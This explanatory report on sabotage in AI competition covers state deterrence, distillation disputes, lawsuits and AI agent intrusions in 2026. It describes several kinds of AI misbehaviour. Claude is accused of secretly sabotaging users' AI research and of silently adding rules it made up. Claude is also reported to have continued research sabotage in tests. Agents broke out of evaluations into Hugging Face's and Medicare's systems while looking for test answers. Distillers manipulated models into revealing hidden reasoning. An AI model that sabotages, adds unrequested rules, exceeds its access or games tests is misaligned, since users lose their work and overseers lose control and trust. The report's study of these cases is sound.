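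Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a related objection soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. A state that gives up an AI project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the threat may not give a state much reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if the race continues. A state might avoid the most dangerous research methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack, and any money it spent protecting its data centres could not go to research. These effects would have some value, but they are more modest than preventing a bid for dominance.

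### Seeing how close a rival is

A state has to know that a project is dangerous before threatening it. Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is difficult in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but these are imperfect signs of progress because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same hardware. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American ones and surprised policymakers in Washington. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for an intelligence service to follow, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites.

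A state may miss a rival's breakthrough and lose the race, or it may mistake a national cloud-computing scheme for a bid for superintelligence and start a needless conflict. As the prize grows, a state would attack on weaker evidence. In the invented example below, an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 20, including the risk of retaliation. The table shows how likely the rival's victory must be before attacking is the better choice.

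| Loss if the rival wins | If sabotage always works | If sabotage works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% |
| 400 | 5% | 10% |

When the loss is 400 and sabotage always works, a state would attack if it saw just over a 5 per cent chance that its rival was about to win. About 19 in 20 attacks on evidence that weak would hit a project that was not about to win. The Allies reasoned similarly about heavy water. Thinking a German bomb possible and very bad was reason enough to act, even if they did not think it likely.

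Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They expect the decisive stage to last months or years, which would leave time to react, and they want inspections to replace guesswork. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy partly supports them in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, arguing that American companies probably cannot keep China from following their technical progress. But he thinks it is easier to know what a rival has built than to predict how that will change the balance of power.

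The reply is fair about the motive for attack, since a frightened government could want to attack without having read a paper on deterrence. It is weaker on the remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but no one will agree to inspections until the threat is believable. A state could break the circle by threatening something else that the rival values, but then it would already be near the top of the escalation ladder.

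### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, the launch of a missile. The nearest equivalent Hendrycks and his co-authors offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They chose it because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

Companies can automate AI research gradually, doing a little more of it with AI each month, which makes it hard to say when a rival should attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this salami slicing, after the tactic of taking something in pieces too small to be worth fighting over. MIRI adds that a company need not aim to automate research, since a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. A foreign government has to judge this progress from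 a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and can keep improving it after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the threshold is unclear. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is still restrained by the uncertainty. In both examples, though, the act is easy to recognise and only the threshold of severity is vague, whereas with AI research a state may not be able to tell that anything has happened.

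In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that a decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years between a scientific advance and its military use. If so, no single month would justify an attack, which undermines the threat of sabotage but also removes much of the reason for making it. He notes that neither government seems so far to expect a sudden defeat. Chinese experts mostly regard the competition as gradual and think using AI matters as much as having the best model. But Mazarr concedes that perceptions count as much as reality, so two governments that came to believe, even wrongly, in a sudden breakthrough could behave as MAIM predicts.

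### Whether the damage would last

Stuxnet gives an idea of how much partial damage could delay an AI project. If sabotage destroyed 11 per cent of the project's chips and the remaining chips had to do all the work, a nine-month job would take about five weeks longer. Spare chips would shorten the delay.

Developers watch the training of a large model closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a saved version, as the San Diego team did with its puzzle. MIRI expects covert attacks to slow a project without stopping it. Its essay mentions AI war games in which the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a reduced speed. This is a limited sample, as the essay acknowledges, and the players risked nothing by continuing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, also calls it implausible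 that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently. Mazarr doubts that even open attacks would halt it permanently, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

In a contest between two states, a delay matters mainly if it changes who is ahead. If sabotage set back a leader with a six-month advantage by a year and didn't affect its rival, the leader would fall behind. If both lost a year, the order would stay the same, but everyone would have an extra year to make the technology safer. Hendrycks and Khoja promise only this kind of extra time. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can check one another's compliance with an agreement.

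Sabotage could also do harm that is hard to repair. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might hesitate to use the model for military purposes, and no backup would restore its confidence. The loss of trust in the Shredder Challenge also lasted longer than the damage to the puzzle.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The result is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39 per cent if each estimate is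 ten points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower. Delaney acknowledges that the steps also depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

### Telling an attack from an accident

A victim of sabotage has to work out whether a failure was deliberate and who caused it. Wildeford and Delaney consider this one of the main differences from nuclear deterrence, in which a country under attack would normally know who had launched the missiles. Advanced AI could make the problem worse, for example by imitating another country's way of writing code.

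Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". They are right about denial, because a wrecked project is lost whether or not its owner can name the saboteur, and a state that expects anonymous sabotage has a reason not to start. But in the same essay, they say that if other communication fails, a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning works only if the rival recognises the failure as an attack, knows who carried it out and understands which project provoked it. Stuxnet met none of these conditions while it remained secret. Its effect on Iran's centrifuges depended partly on Iran not recognising the attack, so an attacker may have to choose between doing lasting damage and sending a clear warning.

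A government could also make the opposite mistake and see an attack where there was none. Delaney's list of covert methods includes hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. A government that expected such tactics would have reason to suspect foreign involvement in an ordinary copper theft or transformer fire. If it retaliated, the two countries could start a vendetta like those in laboratory experiments, which broke out even when neither player had anything to gain. Reassurance between governments could help after an accident, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026. But a denial would be weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would also issue one.

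A third country makes both problems harder. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer war to losing all hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project, China would move closer to first place and would be the obvious suspect. Russia would be somewhat less keen to attack because China would get much of the benefit, which is Konrad's bystander problem, but Russia would escape the consequences if Washington blamed China.

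### Protection that hides the project

The usual response to a threat of sabotage is better security. A company can guard its software more closely, spread its computing over several sites or put hardware underground. These measures also make it harder for a rival to see what the project is for. A rival that cannot tell a medical research programme from a bid for military dominance has less reason to hold back. According to AI Frontiers, a state that fears sabotage has reason to conceal its progress or even to spread false reports that it is behind. Spying to check on a rival can also reveal the secrets needed to overtake it, which gives both sides another reason to resist being watched.

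Supporters of MAIM therefore recommend leaving AI projects partly exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect the projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. According to Delaney, anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should oppose the highest level of computer security, so that other nations can see into the projects and would not need missiles to stop them. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain.

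Leaving an AI project exposed to sabotage is also risky, because a weakness that lets in a cautious superpower may also let in a criminal or a terrorist. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, so its proposal requires security that stops terrorists but still lets a rival state in. Inspectors would be a safer source of information than weak security, if the two countries could agree to admit them.

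Recent RAND work proposes protecting AI projects rather than threatening to sabotage them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI more resilient, whatever course the technology takes. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden it, and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects. He thinks a state that is confident of surviving an attack has less reason to strike first. That removes one motive for sabotage, the fear of being hit, but leaves the fear of falling hopelessly behind. He would address this second fear with better intelligence and continued investment in AI, but the intelligence would be harder to get if both sides hid their projects.

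MIRI would move the line to activities that are easier to see, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge how much research an AI system is doing by itself. Both countries would then have to give up useful and harmless AI along with the dangerous kind, and agree to do so well before either was sure the danger was real.

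## AI companies: copying, secrets and obstruction between rivals

MAIM concerns what governments might do about a future AI project. Since 2025, the companies that build today's models have accused one another of copying, theft of secrets and deliberate obstruction, and unlike governments they can take their disputes to court. Whether they have reason to go further and damage one another's work depends partly on how much more the winner will earn than the losers.

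### Whether one company will take the market

Investors are betting on a very large prize. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But so far no single company is taking all the revenue. Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion that month, and Reuters had put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, above $65 billion at the end of July. Both figures come from unnamed sources, but they suggest that the two companies are similar in size, unlike Uber and Lyft in 2014.

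Companies also lose the technical lead quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 7 September 2026, but a newer Claude model was ahead of both by the end of the month. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates predate the current models, but they indicate that followers catch up. Customers can also use several models at once, as many drivers used both Uber and Lyft.

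A lead could become permanent if the best model made its owner's research much faster. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter post about two Claude models released in November 2026, cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Suppose a company with a six-month lead works 1.9 times as fast as a rival without AI help. After a year, the rival would be almost 17 months behind at its own pace. If the rival had equally good tools, the lead would stay at six months. Companies therefore also compete for access to the best models for AI research.

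The prize gap in AI is already large, but the market is not currently winner-take-all. Companies may still behave as if it were, because they base their decisions on the prize they expect.

### Copying by distillation

Most accusations between AI developers concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when competitors distil those models, and their terms of service usually forbid it.

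In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In its statement to Semafor, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing "indications". Android Authority's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek copied ChatGPT's homework* (2025) adds that OpenAI and Microsoft suspected a link to large amounts of data that someone had extracted from ChatGPT the previous autumn. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" on television but did not present any.

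Anthropic made a similar accusation in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, saying that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic also accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a letter that June, and it has now reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

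On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign against its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the campaign began on 1 July and rose sharply to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users, said it had stopped all of it by 28 July, and linked a core part to people associated with Moonshot. The busiest two days averaged about four requests per user, which would not look suspicious in any one account, so OpenAI presumably had to compare accounts to detect the campaign.

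In October, the news site The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies these as Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017. The July campaign, which news reports often mention alongside this claim, is weak support for it because OpenAI did not begin to release Astra until September, more than a month after it says it ended the campaign.

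### What the accused companies and their defenders answer

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek immediately answered Reuters' questions about Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data showing that the alleged campaigns took place. Two models can also give similar answers without one having learned from the other, for instance if both learned from the same web pages.

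The American companies hold the account records, so outsiders have to trust the accuser, as they did when Lyft counted Uber's cancelled rides. Anthropic's figures are specific enough for an auditor to check. But they measure how much text the accounts collected from Claude, and don't show whether a laboratory trained a model on that text or how much the model improved.

Chinese critics of these accusations say that distillation is common practice. Anthropic partly agrees, calling the method widely used and legitimate. According to Fortune (2026), the February dispute is partly about how to distinguish theft from standard industry practice. The clearest breach Anthropic describes is the use of fraudulent accounts to get around its terms and regional restrictions.

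Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on other people's writing without asking. The New York Times and others are suing OpenAI over this, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge matters to legislators deciding whether to protect a model's answers, because a rule that treated learning from someone else's text as theft would be hard to confine to Chinese laboratories. It doesn't bear on whether DeepSeek or Moonshot copied anything.

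Anthropic has relied mainly on technical defences. It says new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. IBTimes UK's account of the October reports includes a claim that these measures pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, the defences displaced some of the copying, much as football's rule on tackles from behind seems to have displaced fouls. Anthropic's figures would then reflect how well it protects Claude but overstate the fall in copying across the industry.

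### What copying takes from the leader

Distillation reduces the leader's reward for building a model without making the model any worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model earns its developer an extra $100 million a month until a rival can match it. The lead is worth $900 million if matching the model normally takes nine months, but only $300 million if distillation cuts that to three. Customers also get a cheaper alternative sooner.

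Copying could make developers less willing to pay for the next advance and less inclined to damage one another, because a smaller prize gap tends to reduce both effort and sabotage. A company that depends on a rival's answers also has a reason not to wreck the rival's model, since that would cut off its own supply. But copying could also reduce safety, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a leader becomes less careful as its advantage shrinks.

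Distillation is interference when it takes something secret. A model's ordinary answers are not secret, because the developer sells them to anyone who accepts its terms. Collecting them is mainly a breach of contract. The July campaign was closer to espionage. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated its models into revealing "protected reasoning", the intermediate steps that it hides from customers.

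### Secrets that leave with employees

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain source code and other secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described former employees taking files but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. Waymo had faced a similar difficulty in its lawsuit against Uber.

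Apple's dispute with OpenAI concerns electronic devices rather than AI models. OpenAI is developing devices built around its AI, and the designers include people who used to work on the iPhone. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had taken its secrets. Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple, is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu is a member of OpenAI's technical staff. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*, all the defendants deny the claims and say that Apple's case depends on its unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple.

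OpenAI countersued Apple in November, alleging that Apple encourages employees to keep work files in their personal iCloud accounts, then makes them leave on the day they announce a move to a competitor, before anyone can separate the company's files from their own. Almost anyone who leaves could then be accused of theft. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* quotes the complaint, which describes this as a trap Apple can use whenever it wants "to slow down a potential competitor". OpenAI also says that Apple has pressed suppliers not to work with OpenAI, and that an engineer who spent six months at OpenAI took details of an unreleased device and its future plans back to Apple.

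Apple denies trying to suppress competition and says it has found no evidence that anyone took OpenAI's secrets. According to WSVN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight*, Apple also says it trains employees to keep work and personal files apart and does not pursue those who keep files by accident. An Apple spokesperson added that OpenAI was already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. Both companies have asked for a jury trial, and no jury has yet ruled on either company's claims.

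If OpenAI is right, Apple is using lawsuits and pressure on suppliers to raise a rival's costs, which economists would call sabotage. But a company whose designs had been stolen would also sue. OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, so Apple has had many chances both to lose secrets and to find a file on a former employee's phone. Evidence of whether the files were useful to OpenAI, and whether anyone there opened them, could help separate the two explanations. A court can order the companies to produce such records, whereas in the disputes over distillation the accused firms' training data are mostly in China.

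### Cutting off a rival's access

AI developers sell their models to companies that may compete with them, so they can hinder a competitor by refusing to supply it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude it gave Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited a shortage of computing power. The purchase later fell through.

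OpenAI similarly announced in August 2026 that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, another programming tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX also owns xAI, so Cursor had become part of a competitor. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, which gave Cursor's customers 11 weeks to prepare.

Neither company hid what it was doing, so it is clear who was responsible, but the motive is harder to classify. A supplier that stops serving a competitor may want to slow it down, which would be sabotage. It may also want to stop the competitor from studying the product, or to keep scarce computing power for other customers. The harm depends on how good the alternatives are. While several developers have models of similar quality, a tool such as Cursor can send its customers' requests elsewhere. If one developer pulled far ahead, the same refusal would do much more damage, and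 a competition authority would have more reason to intervene.

### An intern at ByteDance

The best-known act of sabotage in AI development took place inside one company. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern, whom it had dismissed in August, had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. ByteDance said its commercial products were unaffected and denied rumours that the damage involved more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). He has reportedly denied responsibility.

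Chinese news reports said he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. If so, he probably wanted more computing time, which a company's research teams have to share. According to anonymous accounts online, he inserted code that disrupted his colleagues' training runs, and they spent weeks looking for the cause. ByteDance has not confirmed those details.

An intern has permission to use the same computers as their colleagues, which a competing company normally lacks. Lazear gave this kind of access as a reason for keeping rivals for promotion apart. To do the same damage, another developer would have to break in or recruit an employee, which would cost more and carry a greater risk of prosecution.

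### Claude's limits on AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had made its model Claude Fable 5 less useful to other AI developers, in a way that users were not meant to notice. The model, released on 9 June, had several safeguards against dangerous uses. If a safeguard detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful Claude model answered instead and the user saw a notice. If the safeguard for AI development was triggered, Fable still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answer less effective and the user saw no notice.

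The policy was in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text, which gave examples such as designing AI chips and the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. This small share came from the people most likely to be working on a competing model.

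Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for AI research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Much of the criticism was about the concealment. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* strongly criticizes the hidden limits but accepts that Anthropic was within its rights to add the visible filters.

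Anthropic apologised the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the hidden limits with the kind of safeguard it used for biology, in which a weaker model answers and the user sees which model it is. Programmers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal and the reason for it.

The company's stated motive was safety. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers whose systems may be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The document also notes that Anthropic's terms already ban using Claude to develop competing models, and one heading calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The same restriction would serve both public safety and the company's business, so it does not by itself show which mattered more.

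The card also considers whether Claude might undermine research at other AI companies without anyone telling it to. Anthropic judged this unlikely. In tests that Anthropic describes as very lightweight, Claude models spoke more favourably of Anthropic than of its competitors, but not to a degree that it considered a tendency to do harm. Outside testers also gave the model underlying Fable 5 tasks in which sabotage of research had already begun, and it continued the sabotage more often than earlier models did. Anthropic does not regard this as an active danger, because the testers had written the first steps themselves.

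### The accusations of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November with a different kind of limit. Anthropic says it used training to reduce some abilities that could speed up AI development, but that ordinary programming is unaffected. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version that was "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". The company disclosed this limit in its documentation, as it had disclosed the first one. But because the new limit doesn't work by switching to a weaker model, a user who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell whether the limit or an ordinary mistake caused it.

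Some users then accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes two cases. The entrepreneur Pietro Schirano said Claude models sabotage AI research at every stage and call it a mistake when he confronts them. He published a tool called DoNotSabotage that stops other software from passing tasks to Claude. Jake Kozloski, who founded the dating service Keeper.AI, said Claude had secretly added rules that ignored users' preferences about skin colour and spoiled a model for estimating IQ. He posted extracts from his sessions.

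Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. He said that in long tasks the model sometimes becomes too cautious and keeps following rules it has made up, and that Anthropic sees this in its own projects too. He called the hidden limits of June a mistake that the company had quickly corrected.

The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A chatbot's confession is weak evidence because, as the software founder Drew Breunig pointed out, a chatbot may apologise for a reasonable decision. Kozloski's extracts could show that Claude changed his project without permission, but not that Anthropic wanted it to. A dating service is also an unlikely target for a company trying to win a race in AI. Schirano's complaint fits the motive better because it concerns AI research, but either the admitted limits or ordinary errors could explain bad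 results.

Anthropic's denial is not independent evidence either. A researcher could test it by giving Fable 5.2 pairs of equally difficult programming tasks, with one task in each pair described as work on a competing AI model, and having people judge the results without knowing which was which. The admitted limits would already explain worse answers on the AI tasks, so hidden faults in code that looked finished would be much stronger evidence of sabotage. The tasks would have to look like real work because Fable 5.2 expresses suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models do, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

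### When a safety restriction becomes sabotage

A company has no general duty to help its competitors, and a rival that loses access to Claude can still do its own work. But a secretly weakened answer can leave the rival worse off than no answer. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to do a job alone, four with Fable's full help and seven with a weaker model. If the limit is visible, the engineer can finish in seven hours with the weaker model or go elsewhere. If it is hidden, the engineer may spend four hours on an answer that turns out not to work and then ten more doing the job alone, for a total of 14. An answer that was only less polished might still have saved time, so the harm depends on how much worse Anthropic made the answers.

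An act motivated by safety can still meet the economists' definition of sabotage, which requires that the saboteur slow a rival and expect some gain from doing so. Anthropic intended to keep other developers from moving as fast as Claude would have allowed, which fits the first part. On the second part, critics think Anthropic gains a commercial advantage. Anthropic could reply that it would want the same limits even if it had no product to sell, because it fears a careless developer.

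One test of that reply is whether Anthropic accepts restrictions that put it at a disadvantage. It already lets vetted organisations apply for fuller help with cybersecurity and biology. The policy would look much more like a safety measure if outside experts decided who could get the same help with AI research, and could approve a direct competitor with good safeguards. It would be even more convincing if Anthropic applied the limits to its own research too, though it would then give up the lead it may consider necessary for safety.

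On this reading, the visible limits withhold help from competitors, while the hidden limits in June came closer to sabotage because they could waste a competitor's work. The hidden limits lasted about two days, and no company has shown that it lost anything because of them.

### The state of the evidence in December 2026

| Alleged act | Main evidence | Answer from the accused | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
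| Chinese laboratories distilled Claude and OpenAI's models | Counts of accounts and requests published by the accusers; anonymous sources for Astra | Moonshot denies it | Alleged |
| OpenAI took xAI's secrets | Files that former employees allegedly took | Denied | Dismissed in February 2026, with permission to amend |
| OpenAI took Apple's secrets | Apple's complaint | Denied | In court |
| Apple took OpenAI's secrets and obstructed it | OpenAI's counterclaim | Denied | In court |
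| Anthropic withdrew supply from Windsurf, and OpenAI announced the same for Cursor | The companies' own statements | Both acted openly | Established |
| Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers | The system card | Admitted, with an apology | Established, but no proven damage to a rival |
| Claude sabotages users' work on purpose | Users' accounts and extracts | Denied | Alleged |
| An intern damaged training runs at ByteDance | ByteDance's statement | Reportedly denied | Confirmed by the company, but not an attack by a rival firm |

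There is no publicly confirmed case of one AI developer deliberately damaging another's models, data or training runs. AI agents did break into other organisations' systems in 2026, but nobody has shown that a developer ordered them to harm a competitor.

Such cases could exist without anyone outside knowing. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons. If the accounts from ByteDance are right, the intern's colleagues lost weeks before they found the cause, even though they controlled the computers and could question everyone who used them. A company that suspected a competitor would have neither advantage. It might also keep quiet so that customers and investors didn't learn that someone had gained access to its systems.

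## The AI intrusions of 2026 and the rules for reporting them

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, found that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little human help. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and the models had looked for the test's answers outside the test environment.

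Agents built by Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other organisations' systems in 2026, and OpenAI's agents did so again in Australia. No published evidence shows that a company ordered these intrusions, so they do not count as sabotage. But a victim who finds an intruder cannot tell at first whether anybody sent it. The cases therefore give some idea of how long a victim would take to notice and trace a deliberate attack by a rival.

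### Dates and delays

| Victim | Agent's developer | Act (2026) | Who noticed | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Three organisations | Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Three companies | Google | May | Irregular told Google in late July | Google, 18 September, after a newspaper report |
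| One unnamed company | Meta | Not published | Irregular told Meta in late July | Meta, 5 August, after a news report |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September |

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers. It was involved in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, in which a faulty set-up gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July.

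The next table gives the delays in days. The ranges allow for companies that published only the month of the act.

| Case | From the act to identifying the developer | From then to telling the victim | From the act to public naming of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Google | At most about 90 | Not published | 110–140 |
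| Medicare portal | At most 54 | At least 29 | 96 |

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed the intruder by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the two organisations the company had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

Most of the other discoveries followed from the Hugging Face case. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review it started partly because of the Hugging Face case. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, the others might have stayed hidden for much longer. There may be cases that nobody has found, so these delays are probably shorter than the true average.

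In the Medicare case, nearly half of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not e-mail Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The team wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail arrived.

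Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The government and OpenAI say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. OpenAI said its models had been looking for statistics about Australia during an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

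### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

Hugging Face first announced the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could say that an autonomous agent had carried it out, but not which model the agent used or who ran it. OpenAI's technical report describes what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about activity inside OpenAI led its security staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among the files OpenAI's agents had stored. When they warned Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of those logins during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

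Each company had half of the evidence, and they found the answer by sharing it. A company that had ordered the intrusion would have had no reason to contact the other. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name without help, but a careful attacker would try not to leave a server name behind.

Hugging Face distributes free alternatives to OpenAI's models, so the intrusion could easily have looked like an attack by a competitor if Hugging Face had traced it alone. The San Diego puzzle team made a similar inference when it suspected the contest leader. But OpenAI explained itself quickly, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

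OpenAI also had earlier chances to prevent the intrusion. Around 26 May, 46 days before it began, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' communications at the time.

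### Whether a company would have to report sabotage

Several laws require reports of AI or cybersecurity incidents, but their authors were thinking mainly of accidents, misuse and harm to the public.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
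| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
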